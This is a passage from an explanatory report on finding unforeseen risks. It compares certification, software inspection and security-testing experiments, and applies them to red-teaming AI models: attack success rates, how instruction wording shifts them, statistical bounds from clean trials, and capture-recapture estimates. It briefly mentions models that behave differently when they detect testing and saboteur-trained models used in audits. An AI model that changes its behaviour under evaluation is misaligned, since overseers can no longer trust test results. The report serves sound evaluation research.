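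He found 173 possible problems, then went back to the standard and discarded 52 that came from his own reconstruction of the argument. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence and 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations. Most of the other 33 involved vague wording.

A company must explain why its chosen assurance requirements are suitable, but the official guidance accepts any explanation that does not obviously contradict the rest of the security target. A reader might reasonably think the evaluators had judged the evidence sufficient for the product's intended use, when they had only checked that the company gave a reason. Graydon and Kelly also found no adequate requirement to show that the final product was built from the source code the evaluators had studied.

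The count of 121 problems is one person's judgement, and Graydon was not a security specialist. He also deliberately left out the separate manual that tells evaluators how to apply the standard, so some of the problems are smaller in practice. For example, he objected that the standard did not define the levels of attack a product must resist, but the manual explains how to calculate them. Still, he found these gaps in a few weeks, after several committees had already reviewed and revised the standard.

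### The open-ended search inside the standard

Defenders of Common Criteria can reply that it was never just a checklist. A guide from IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, explains that evaluators must also look for vulnerabilities themselves. They search public sources for flaws in similar products, study the company's documents for weak points, and try to break in where an attack seems feasible. At EAL1 they see only a description of the product's external interfaces. From EAL2 they also study its internal design. From EAL4 they also study its source code and must use Weissman's flaw hypothesis method.

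This search is open-ended, but evaluators judge its findings by a fixed rule. They give each possible attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. In one of IPA's examples, an expert adapts a tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks, which scores 12 points. A product with this weakness would pass at EAL1 to EAL3, where it must resist only attacks that score up to 9, but would fail at EAL4, where it must resist attacks that score up to 13.

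A product can receive a certificate even though its evaluators know how to break it. They also disregard any weakness that cannot arise if the security target's assumptions hold, and any fault that leaves the listed security functions intact. A flaw that lets an attacker shut the product down may therefore not count, even if an open-ended search has found it.

Sometimes evaluators search for flaws and still miss one. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab reported a flaw in chips made by the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips are used in YubiKeys, small devices for logging in to websites. An attacker with physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill could copy a device's secret key. Roche writes that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of scrutiny.

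This case comes closer to an unforeseen danger than the earlier ones. Infineon had built in a defence against this general kind of attack, but it was too weak. Researchers had not previously shown that the type of calculation at fault was vulnerable, and a 2020 paper had called it safe for that reason.

Roche's open-ended search eventually found the flaw, but the evaluators had also been required to search open-endedly, and they had access to the source code, which he lacked. He had more freedom to follow one idea. He worked on it in bursts over two years, giving up in the summer of 2023 and returning to it in early 2024, which few paid evaluations could allow. Some certified products apparently had the flaw and needed updated software and a new certificate, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Roche still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because a device that resists everything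 except a costly physical attack is much safer than none.

### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer that writes its own threat model and chooses its own tests is much like a company that writes its own security target. Anyone who relies on the results needs to know which version the developer tested, with which safeguards and tools, and against which kinds of attacker.

The experience with laboratories probably carries over to AI too, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluators, and to publish enough of their work for others to check it. Common Criteria's points for attacks resemble FAR.AI's estimates of how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. Either can be used to set a pass mark without claiming that a product is unbreakable. But an AI developer also needs a way to act on findings that no pass mark covers, such as GPT-4o's imitation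 of its users' voices.

Other parts of the method transfer poorly to general-purpose AI models. Common Criteria evaluators can compare a product with its specification and read its code to check whether it works as intended. Evaluators of these models have neither a full specification nor readable code, so they have to rely much more on tests of the finished product, as in the comparison with aircraft engines.

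AI models also change too quickly for this kind of certification. An evaluation as long as Microsoft's three-year one would outlast several generations of models, and a developer may change a model's safeguards or connect it to new tools within weeks of release. The Ware Report advised testing again after every significant change, which suits AI better than a single certificate if the tests are quick enough to repeat.

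## Which method finds more faults: experiments in software engineering

Certification records show some of the flaws that evaluators missed, but not whether people with more freedom would have found them, because nobody had both kinds of tester examine the same product under the same conditions. Since the 1990s, software engineers have run experiments that make this comparison. Some participants look for faults with a list or a written plan, others search as they please, and the researchers count the faults each group finds.

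No method consistently finds the most faults. Bare checklists have done surprisingly poorly compared with no guidance at all, but free exploration has also done much worse than following a written plan.

### Reading requirements

Many software companies inspect documents before they have a program to test. Several reviewers read a document separately, note possible faults and then meet to agree on a list. In ad hoc reading, reviewers follow their own interests and experience, as *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) explains. In checklist reading, they all work through the same questions. In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows a procedure for finding one type of fault, or for reading the document as someone in a particular role, such as a tester, would.

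In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published a comparison of the three methods, with 48 graduate students as reviewers. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected the requirements for a water-level monitor (24 pages, 42 known faults) and for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). The researchers had not planted any of the faults. Each reviewer had two hours to read alone.

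All the reviewers received a general classification of faults, and the ad hoc reviewers received nothing else. The checklist reviewers also had detailed questions, such as what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it. In the scenario teams, one reviewer looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. The table gives the average share of the known faults that a team found.

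| Participants and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Every time, the scenario teams did best and the checklist teams came last, even though the scenario teams' instructions covered only about half of the faults on the checklist. The gap between the checklist and ad hoc teams was statistically significant among the professionals, but could easily have been chance among the students.

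The professional results come from only 12 inspections, four with each method. Teams that started with scenarios had to use them in the second round too, because the researchers feared that scenarios would influence any freer reading that followed. Those teams may simply have been better. The ad hoc reviewers also had the classification of faults, so they were not searching entirely without a list.

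On average, the professional teams found another 5% of the faults in their meetings but left out nearly 7% that one of their members had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues persuaded reviewers to drop some faults and that reviewers forgot others. A release committee could lose a red teamer's discovery in the same way.

Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, then repeated the experiment independently with the original researchers' materials and found no advantage for scenarios. Like the original researchers, they found that the meetings did not raise the detection rate. Another student experiment also failed to confirm the advantage. The researchers in these two experiments thought their students might have had too many new things to learn at once. A later analysis that pooled five experiments on this kind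 of scenario still favoured it, but with a large margin of uncertainty.

### Reading code in a role

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried a different kind of scenario on requirements documents, assigning each reviewer the viewpoint of someone who would have to use the document. In an experiment at NASA, individual reviewers with assigned viewpoints found more defects in some documents than reviewers who used NASA's own method.

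*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes the largest industrial test of roles, run at the German company Bosch Telecom in 1998. The researchers trained 60 professional developers in three groups of 20. Each developer inspected one piece of code with a checklist and another in a role, and the researchers varied the order. The pieces came from Bosch's own products and were 375 to 915 lines long.

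The checklist had 27 questions on a single page, such as whether the program declares every variable before using it. The roles were more demanding. A "code analyst" wrote down what each function did and compared the description with the specification. A "tester" made up test cases and worked out by hand what the code would do with them. The researchers then combined the findings of either two checklist readers or one analyst and one tester.

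On average, the pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the group and method. Based on the figures Laitenberger and colleagues report, the pairs with roles found about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points more of the defects than the checklist pairs in the three groups. The 9-point difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the combined result was. Reading in a role took longer in two of the groups, but the pairs with roles spent less time per defect in all three, partly because their meetings were more efficient. More of the developers also felt they had understood the code when they read it in a role.

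An author of the code or another experienced developer had inserted most of the defects, adding 8 to 16 typical ones to each piece of code. The researchers also counted any real defects that participants reported. Every group had guidance, so the experiment cannot show whether the checklist helped at all.

Laitenberger and colleagues had several reasons to expect the checklist to do worse. Checklists often come from records of past defects, so inspectors may overlook whole classes of defect that nobody has recorded. Many lists are long and do not explain how to answer their questions. Checklists also don't require inspectors to show their work, so a colleague who sees a tick can't tell what the inspector examined. An analyst or tester produces a description or a set of test cases, which the Bosch researchers collected to check that people had followed the method.

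That last advantage would be useful in an AI release decision. A developer that asks a red teamer to act as a fraudster could request both the fraud plan and a verdict on whether the model helped. Reviewers could then see which steps the red teamer had tried and suggest others.

### Why the results conflict

The Bosch experiment changed two things at once. Readers with roles had a procedure to follow and divided the work, whereas both checklist readers answered the same questions. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, partly separated these changes by giving 43 graduate students either a full scenario or a short checklist written for the same role. The step-by-step guidance made no detectable difference to how many defects the students found or how efficiently they found them, and the students preferred the checklists.

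In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell tested whether the benefit comes from giving people different roles. Thirty students read as users, designers or testers, and there was no significant difference in which defects the three roles found. If that is generally true, a company gains little by having one person read a document as a user and another as a tester, rather than both as testers. The Bosch pairs worked on code and had more experience, which may explain why roles helped them.

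Other comparisons are just as mixed. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found that the two methods were equal in defects found, effort and false alarms when reviewers collaborated through shared software. *Linking Use Cases and Associated Requirements* (2021) reviews several studies in which reading with scenarios or roles did slightly better than either method, but also one in which checklists did better than roles.

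In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments statistically. For requirements documents, teams with roles found more faults than ad hoc readers but fewer than teams with checklists. This almost reverses Porter and Votta's ranking, in which the checklist came last, although they tested a different kind of scenario. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. People who had helped develop scenarios or roles ran several of the favourable experiments, including those at Lucent, NASA and Bosch.

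So software engineering has not proved the value of a search guided by roles. The evidence is somewhat better for guiding the search by what matters to users. *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) reports a repeat of an earlier experiment in which some reviewers used a checklist and others worked through examples of how people would use the system. The reviewers who worked from examples found more of the faults that were most critical to users, and found them faster, and the repeat confirmed this result. Microsoft's red team follows a similar principle when it starts with a possible harm and works backwards.

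All these experiments also have a scoring problem that matters for unlisted risks. Researchers can calculate a detection rate only for the faults they know about. A reviewer who notices something unexpected gets credit only if the researchers recognise it as a fault, and a fault that both the reviewers and the researchers miss does not lower anybody's score.

### Testing with and without a script

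In scripted testing, testers write detailed test cases before trying out the program, each with steps to follow and an expected result. In exploratory testing, they decide what to try next as they learn how the program behaves.

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius compared testing with and without a script in 2007. They had 79 advanced students test an open-source program for 90 minutes each way. The program contained natural defects and others that the researchers had planted. The students found about as many defects with a script as without one, and the defects were similar in type, severity and difficulty. But the scripted sessions produced significantly more false reports, in which a student described a defect that wasn't there.

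Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and the text editor jEdit. Again the two methods found similar numbers of defects, and scripts led to more false reports. Exploratory testing was more efficient because the students did not have to design test cases first, but it was harder to decide what to test and to record what they had done. Itkonen and Mäntylä also point out that scripts make testing easier to manage and control in a large organisation.

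A third group of experiments favoured exploration more clearly. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) had 24 professionals and 46 students test software in 90-minute sessions. The exploratory testers found significantly more defects, including more of the severe and hard-to-find ones. This time the two methods did not differ significantly in false reports.

Developsense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a practitioner's critique of the 2007 experiment, argues that researchers wrongly treat exploratory testing as one technique. An exploratory tester can use any technique, including a list, and drop it when something more interesting turns up. The experiments therefore compare particular groups doing particular kinds of exploration, and what students find in 90 minutes may be a poor predictor of what a specialist can find in a month.

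A text editor is also easier to test than a language model. If a search command fails, the tester can repeat the same steps and normally see it fail again, and most people will agree that it should have worked. Language models are less consistent, and testers may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. These problems make both scripted and open-ended testing less reliable, though a script is at least easy to repeat.

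### Breaking into medical records

Security testing is closer to red teaming, and there testing from a written plan has found more faults than free exploration. Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams published the comparison in 2011, using two real patient-record systems, OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR. Austin's *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* gives the details.

Austin's team began with free exploration, so that the other methods could not give the explorers ideas. The explorers logged in, went through the pages and tried whatever attacks their experience suggested. Next, the team used two software tools. One attacked the running system automatically, and the other, a static analyser, searched the code for suspicious patterns without running it. People then checked every alarm the tools raised.

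For the written plan, Austin used results from an earlier study by Ben Smith and Williams. They had picked out the actions and objects in each sentence of the stated requirements for health record systems, then applied common attack patterns to turn them into 137 security tests.

| Method | Real flaws in OpenEMR | Hours of work | Real flaws in Tolven | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 12 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
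| Written test plan | 63 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
| Automated attacks | 710 | 10 | 22 | 1 |
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 40 | 50 | 18 |

The tools found far more flaws than people did, but many were repeats of the same mistake. For example, the static analyser found 984 places where OpenEMR was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. OpenEMR sent all its database queries through one poorly protected method. False alarms also made up 74% of the analyser's reports on OpenEMR and 98% of those on Tolven.

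The comparison between the two manual methods is more relevant to red teaming. The 67 hours for each system include the 60 that Smith and Williams spent developing the plan, which they did only once. Running the tests took six to eight hours per system. Counting the planning time once, the plan found a total of 100 flaws in about 74 hours, while free exploration found 12 in 45.

Two-thirds of the plan's 100 findings were failures of the audit log, the record of who did what in the system. A hospital needs that record to find out who has read a patient's file, but someone trying to break in is unlikely to think of checking it. The people writing the plan had to consider it because they were working through the requirements one at a time. Without these findings, the plan's lead shrinks to 34 flaws against 12.

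The two methods also found different kinds of flaw. The plan found 83 design flaws and 17 coding errors, whereas all but one of the flaws the explorers found were coding errors. In OpenEMR, Austin counts two SQL injection flaws for the explorers and only one for the plan, so his counts do not quite support his statement that the plan caught everything there that the explorers had caught.

This result is a serious problem for the view that skilled people will do best without a list, but it is only one comparison. The explorers had half as long with Tolven as with OpenEMR, and a different group might have found more. Williams had helped write the plan and also supervised Austin's research. The plan was much better than a generic checklist because it was derived from what these systems were supposed to do. Austin also found that an official certification body's test scripts would have missed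 the common coding flaws his team exploited.

None of the methods could have replaced the rest. Static analysis found 1,371 flaws across both systems. Free exploration had found five of these, the automated attacks five and the written plan six. Even when two methods found the same type of flaw, they usually found it in different places. Two students who later examined Tolven for a class combined several tools with manual testing and found flaws that Austin's team had missed with all four methods. One of their attacks worked in five input fields. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* added a third health record system, PatientOS, and again found very little overlap between the methods.

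Exploration did better in a later study. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied the same four kinds of method to another open-source medical records system. Static analysis again found the most flaws, but free exploration found more severe ones, and each method found some that the others missed. The manual methods found about as many flaws per hour as the automated tools, or more, unlike in Austin's study.

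For a release decision, the severity of faults matters more than their number, because one fault that exposes every patient's record can be worse than a thousand minor ones. The study by Elder and colleagues therefore gives some support to free exploration, but it also suggests that a developer who wants to find as many faults as possible should use both methods, because they find different faults. This is the most consistent result in the security experiments, and it holds whichever method did better.

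According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), researchers from the security company AISLE have since used AI-assisted analysis to find 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, which more than 100,000 healthcare providers now use. The vulnerabilities included SQL injection, as they had in 2011. The result shows that an AI-assisted search can find serious flaws in a much-studied system, but not how it compares with people working alone, because no human team searched the same version for the same amount of time.

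### Looking for threats in a design

Developers can also look for threats before a system is built. Microsoft's STRIDE method gives them six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, then ask which of the six could happen at each part.

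For *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (2015), Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science apply the technique, STRIDE, to a design and compared the results with an expert analysis. About four in five of the threats the students listed were correct, but the students missed nearly two-thirds of those on the experts' list. They found fewer than two correct threats per hour.

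The students had a category for every threat they missed, so a list of categories does not ensure that people will think of the threats within them. AI developers have the same problem when a framework includes an entry as broad as "loss of control", which names a danger but leaves readers to work out most of what it could involve. The study had no group that searched without STRIDE, so free brainstorming might have done better or worse. The experts may also have missed threats, which makes their list an imperfect standard for judging the students.

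### Approval before release

Finding a fault does not by itself stop a release, so software companies have added reviews that can block one. Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, reviewers check a product's threat models, test results and remaining bugs before it ships, using standards that the product team agreed on earlier. The product can pass, pass with exceptions that the team must deal with later, or go to senior management if the reviewers and the team cannot agree. The review depends on how thoroughly people looked for flaws in the preceding months, since Microsoft does not intend it as a last-minute search.

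Some evidence suggests that formal approval does little to make ordinary software more reliable. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed more than 23,000 survey responses about how organisations deliver software, including how often changes to a live system failed and needed repair. Teams that needed approval from a manager or committee outside the team released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure, and their changes failed about as often as those of other teams. Teams that had colleagues review one another's changes, or had no approval process, performed better overall.

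The researchers relied on what people reported about their own workplaces, and organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval committees. They also studied frequent, mostly small failures. A committee that makes no difference to these might still prevent a rare disaster, and a survey could hardly detect that. But their explanation is relevant to AI companies. They suggest that people outside a team who look briefly at a complicated change seldom understand it well enough to spot what is wrong.

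Many software companies also widen access gradually, as some AI developers do. They release a change to perhaps 1% of users first and switch back to the old version if errors appear. This works well for faults that appear quickly and do little harm to the first users, but less well when only a few people would misuse the product, because they may not be among the first 1%.

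## What a search that finds nothing can prove

Researchers who compare testing methods usually know about some of the faults in advance, so they can tell when a tester has missed one. A developer about to release a model cannot check its red team this way. If the team searches for three weeks and reports nothing serious, the model may be safe, or the team may have been inexperienced, short of time or looking in the wrong places. This ambiguity is the main objection to open-ended analysis. Other people can usually check a discovery regardless of who made it, but they cannot interpret a search that found nothing without knowing who searched, for how long and with what access.

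CSET (2025) wrote after a workshop on AI testing that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there is none. Yet when a company announces that it will red-team a model for safety, people often take this as a promise that the model will be safe. Bengio and colleagues add that testers frequently miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

### How much depends on the searchers

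*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and the first two versions of Claude. The exercises varied widely in time and access. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two companies red-teamed for six or seven months before release. Some experts could use a version of the model without its safeguards.

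The time limits affected which harms people looked for. Some crowdworkers kept returning to one kind because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Someone who knows only that a company red-teamed its model can't tell how widely the testers searched.

The survey also has evidence for red teaming. In all six cases, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But none of these discoveries led a company to withhold its model, and the public saw specific examples in only three cases.

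Even the wording of the instructions can change the results. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues collected instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. They had a language model rewrite these into 45 versions, each naming one of three areas of harm, some more precisely than others. An AI attacker then used each version to write prompts and tried them on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

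Changing the area of harm altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Part of the effect of harm area is real, because models may resist some harms better than others, but the wording of the instructions also mattered. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. Against one well-guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but only about 5% succeeded when they named the manufacture of the poison ricin, apparently because the more explicit prompts triggered refusals.

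No people took part in this experiment, so human red teams may react differently. The apparent effect of examples may also come from other differences between the original instructions. The researchers counted successful attacks, not different kinds of problem. Even so, two companies could plausibly report different success rates for the same model because they worded the task differently.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how many findings match when several human red teams search the same AI model separately. The closest measurement is of AI tools that look for security flaws in ordinary software. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had each of five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan each of the same ten small applications five times. They compared the results with those of a conventional analyser from Snyk, the security company they work for.

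When a Claude configuration found a flaw on Snyk's list, it usually found that flaw in every scan (134 of 158 cases). Its other reports varied much more. Of these 161 reports, 80 appeared in only one of the five scans and 22 appeared in all five. A developer who ran one scan would therefore have received a partly random selection of them. Newer models may be more consistent, and Snyk has a commercial interest in showing that its own product is more consistent.

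Agreement between scans did not show that a report was correct. In one application, all 25 scans reported a way to attack a database, but the program only simulated having one. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed. Agreement also did not show that a search was complete. One configuration gave perfectly stable results on the largest application but missed every listed flaw of a type that lets attackers reach files they should not see each time it ran.

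### What a clean set of trials shows

When a fixed test finds no failures, a developer can at least calculate how much that rules out. Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of requests of a certain kind, and the developer tries n of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance that the model handles all n safely is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The developer wants to know how high p could be without making a clean result implausible. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value of p that would give a clean result only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

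After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. But if people make 10 million such requests, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

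The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. Three thousand clean trials may be enough if the worst outcome is a rude reply, but they are far too few if a single failure could give someone working instructions for a biological weapon. Running 30 million trials is rarely practical, which is one reason developers rely on several safeguards and on arguments about how a harm would occur, as well as on test results.

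The bound also covers only the kind of request that the developer sampled. If the chemistry tutor's filter had blocked 3,000 out of 3,000 dangerous answers in the chat window, it would still have let every dangerous worksheet through, because it did not read files. Much smaller changes can also matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites research in which models' safe behaviour did not carry over to prompts with the same meaning but a different structure. More trials lower the bound for requests like those already tried, but they set no bound for untested categories.

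Attackers don't choose their requests at random, either. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it, so an average failure rate is a better guide to ordinary use than to deliberate misuse. The formula also doesn't fit a red team's work, because 3,000 variations on one trick are closer to a single attempt than to 3,000 independent ones.

The developer must also recognise failures when they occur. Many companies use an AI judge to score large numbers of replies, but *When Scanners Lie* (2026) shows that two judges can disagree about the same replies. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner complained that an automated scorer could give different scores for the same prompt. If a judge detects only half of the real failures, then after 3,000 apparently clean trials the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.2%, rather than 0.1%.

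Such differences make it hard to compare companies' own results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, concludes that red-teaming exercises rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison of attack success rates. Shared tests like those of Gray Swan and FAR.AI avoid part of this problem because the same organisation attacks every model.

### Estimating what two teams missed

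An open-ended search has no fixed set of trials to count. But if two teams search the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the first team finds 20 problems (n₁) and the second finds 15 (n₂), and 6 problems appear on both lists (m). The second team has found 6 of the first team's 20 problems, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the other problems, then its 15 findings should also be about 30% of the total, N. In symbols, n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives:

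N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different problems, so about 21 remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. It would have been about 43 if the lists had shared seven problems, and 60 if they had shared five. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a version of the formula for small counts, which adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47.

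A larger error arises when some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose the model has 250 problems, 10 of them easy to find and 240 hard. The first team finds 8 easy problems and 12 hard ones, and the second finds 7 easy and 8 hard. If the teams work independently, they will on average have 5.6 easy problems and 0.4 hard ones in common, or 6 in all. The three numbers are the same as before (20, 15 and 6), so the formula again gives a total of 50, which would leave 21 problems unfound when there are actually 221.

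The estimate is too low because both teams tend to find the easy problems. The overlap makes their search look thorough, although they have found hardly any of the hard ones. Readers can't detect this from the three totals. Two teams with the same training, tools or instructions will produce a similar error if they tend to notice and overlook the same things.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams divide the work, their lists will share few problems however well they search. They may also describe the same problem so differently that nobody recognises the match. If this happened with three of the six shared problems, the estimate would double to 100. Such confusion is likely when testing language models, because testers may disagree about whether ten successful prompts reveal ten weaknesses or one.

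The formula can greatly overestimate the total when two methods are good at finding different kinds of flaws. In Austin's study of medical records software, the static analyser found 1,371 flaws and the explorers found 12, with five in common. The formula would give a total of about 3,290, but the real number could be much smaller because the explorers were good at finding flaws that the analyser could not detect.

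Stephen Eick, Lawrence Votta and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992, treating each inspector's list of defects as a separate catch. The method has had a mixed record since. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites their paper and a 2004 review of later research for the conclusion that the method fails when inspectors' findings depend on one another. This is a serious limitation because inspectors usually read the same document and have similar training.

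Theodoro's own experiments show how much the choice of searchers matters, although they concern missing records rather than undiscovered flaws. The task was to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when no log was complete. Two of the logs recorded activity as it happened, and Theodoro deliberately interrupted both at the same time. Another record showed the state of the system at the end. With all three, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two activity logs, it did so in 10. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of technical faults.)

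In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final record could not show. The interval then contained the true number only about 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, and an auditor could not have told from the result that it was wrong.

A developer can still use capture-recapture as a warning. If two good teams produce long lists of problems with almost nothing in common, many more probably remain, unless the teams were looking in different places. Heavy overlap is weaker evidence that few remain. If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined, so it gives no estimate in the case where a developer would most like one.

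### Making a blank result more informative

Supporters of open-ended analysis can answer much of the objection by planning and documenting the search better. Security testers who attack ordinary computer systems already agree on goals, a threat model, rules and reporting requirements with the organisation that hires them, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). AI red teams often lack clear arrangements for holding either side accountable.

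A developer can decide before a search begins how much effort to put into it and when to stop. Otherwise, the developer could stop as soon as the results looked good, or repeat a test until it showed no failures. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.1%. A set of 3,000 trials then has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the developer runs ten such sets and publishes only the best, it has about a 40% chance of having one with no failures to report.

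For open-ended work, the simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of hours, but time may run out while testers are still finding new kinds of problem. Another rule uses the Good-Turing estimate, one of the methods *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes for estimating the probability of unseen events. The developer counts the kinds of problem that have appeared in exactly one report and divides by the total number of reports. If testers have filed 200 reports and 12 kinds of problem have appeared only once, the chance that the next report will describe a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. The developer could promise to test for a minimum number of hours and to continue until this figure falls below 2%.

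This rule works only if testers keep searching widely. The crowdworkers who returned to the same easy harm would have produced many similar reports, and the estimated chance of a new discovery would soon have fallen close to zero, even though most of the model was still unexamined.

The developer can also check whether the team could have found a problem. CSET suggests having testers attack a version of the model without safeguards as well as the protected one. If they get dangerous advice only from the unprotected version, the safeguards probably made the difference. If they fail with both, either the model lacks the knowledge or the testers lack the skill, and the test provides little evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic's test with models trained as saboteurs was a similar check on its audit.

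Using several teams makes the result less dependent on one group's habits. The teams should not share findings until they have finished, and they should differ in expertise and methods, so five runs of the same AI auditor do not count as five independent teams. Biologists working by hand and security specialists using automated tools are less likely to miss the same things than two groups of security specialists. Because their findings may overlap less, a capture-recapture estimate of the remaining problems may be too high, but before a release it is safer to overestimate them than to underestimate them.

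The developer should then publish what the teams did and what they left out. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey proposes a list of questions for every exercise, including which version of the model the team tested, who took part, what instructions and resources they had, and whether others could reproduce the work. It also calls for reports to identify important areas of risk the team knowingly left unexamined. The later study of red-teaming instructions recommends publishing the instructions, or at least describing their main features if the exact words could help someone misuse the model.

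A detailed account of weak or untested areas could help attackers, so companies have good reason not to publish one. They can give the full record to a regulator or outside reviewer and publish a shorter version. Even the full record can include only the gaps in testing that somebody noticed.

Finally, because a model's answers vary, testers should repeat both successful and failed attacks. If an attack works one time in 20, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing. The tester needs about 60 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%, as the 3/n formula suggests. Repeating a successful attack shows how often it works, and repeating it after a repair shows whether the repair helped. People still have to check that the finding is real, because an AI tool can report the same false alarm 25 times.

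### Better procedure, same questions

With these measures in place, a developer can report a blank result fairly precisely. For example, it might say that six specialists with the same access as a paying customer spent 500 hours trying to get usable weapons advice and failed, although they succeeded with the unprotected model. That is evidence of how much effort an attacker of similar skill would need, and it supports releasing the model much better than a statement that red teaming found no serious problems.

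But the specialists were looking for weapons advice. Although they might have noticed something else, their failure to report it would be very weak evidence that it wasn't there. As Feffer and colleagues point out in the 2026 study, an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never asked to look for. Giving testers complete freedom doesn't entirely solve this, since they still bring their own ideas about what counts as a problem and how to recognise one.

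If five independent teams had tested GPT-4o for an agreed time, repeated every finding and published complete records, but judged its replies only from transcripts, all five would have missed its imitation of users' voices. Neither the overlap between their lists of findings nor a falling rate of new discoveries would have indicated that they had missed anything. A developer can set aside time for testers to challenge the instructions and the scoring method, but it can't guarantee that one of them will think of listening to the recordings.

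## What happens to fixed thresholds as models improve

If-then commitments also depend on negative test results, because a developer can go ahead without stronger safeguards as long as tests don't show that a model has reached a capability threshold. This is easiest while models are clearly too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of what happens once that is no longer clear, because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and explained most of the changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records them.

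### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Ruling out a capability, by showing that a model is too weak to have it, usually takes much less work than ruling it in, by showing that the model has it. A model that fails easy written questions about virology would make a poor weapons adviser, but one that passes might too. Even a failed test is weaker evidence than it seems if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

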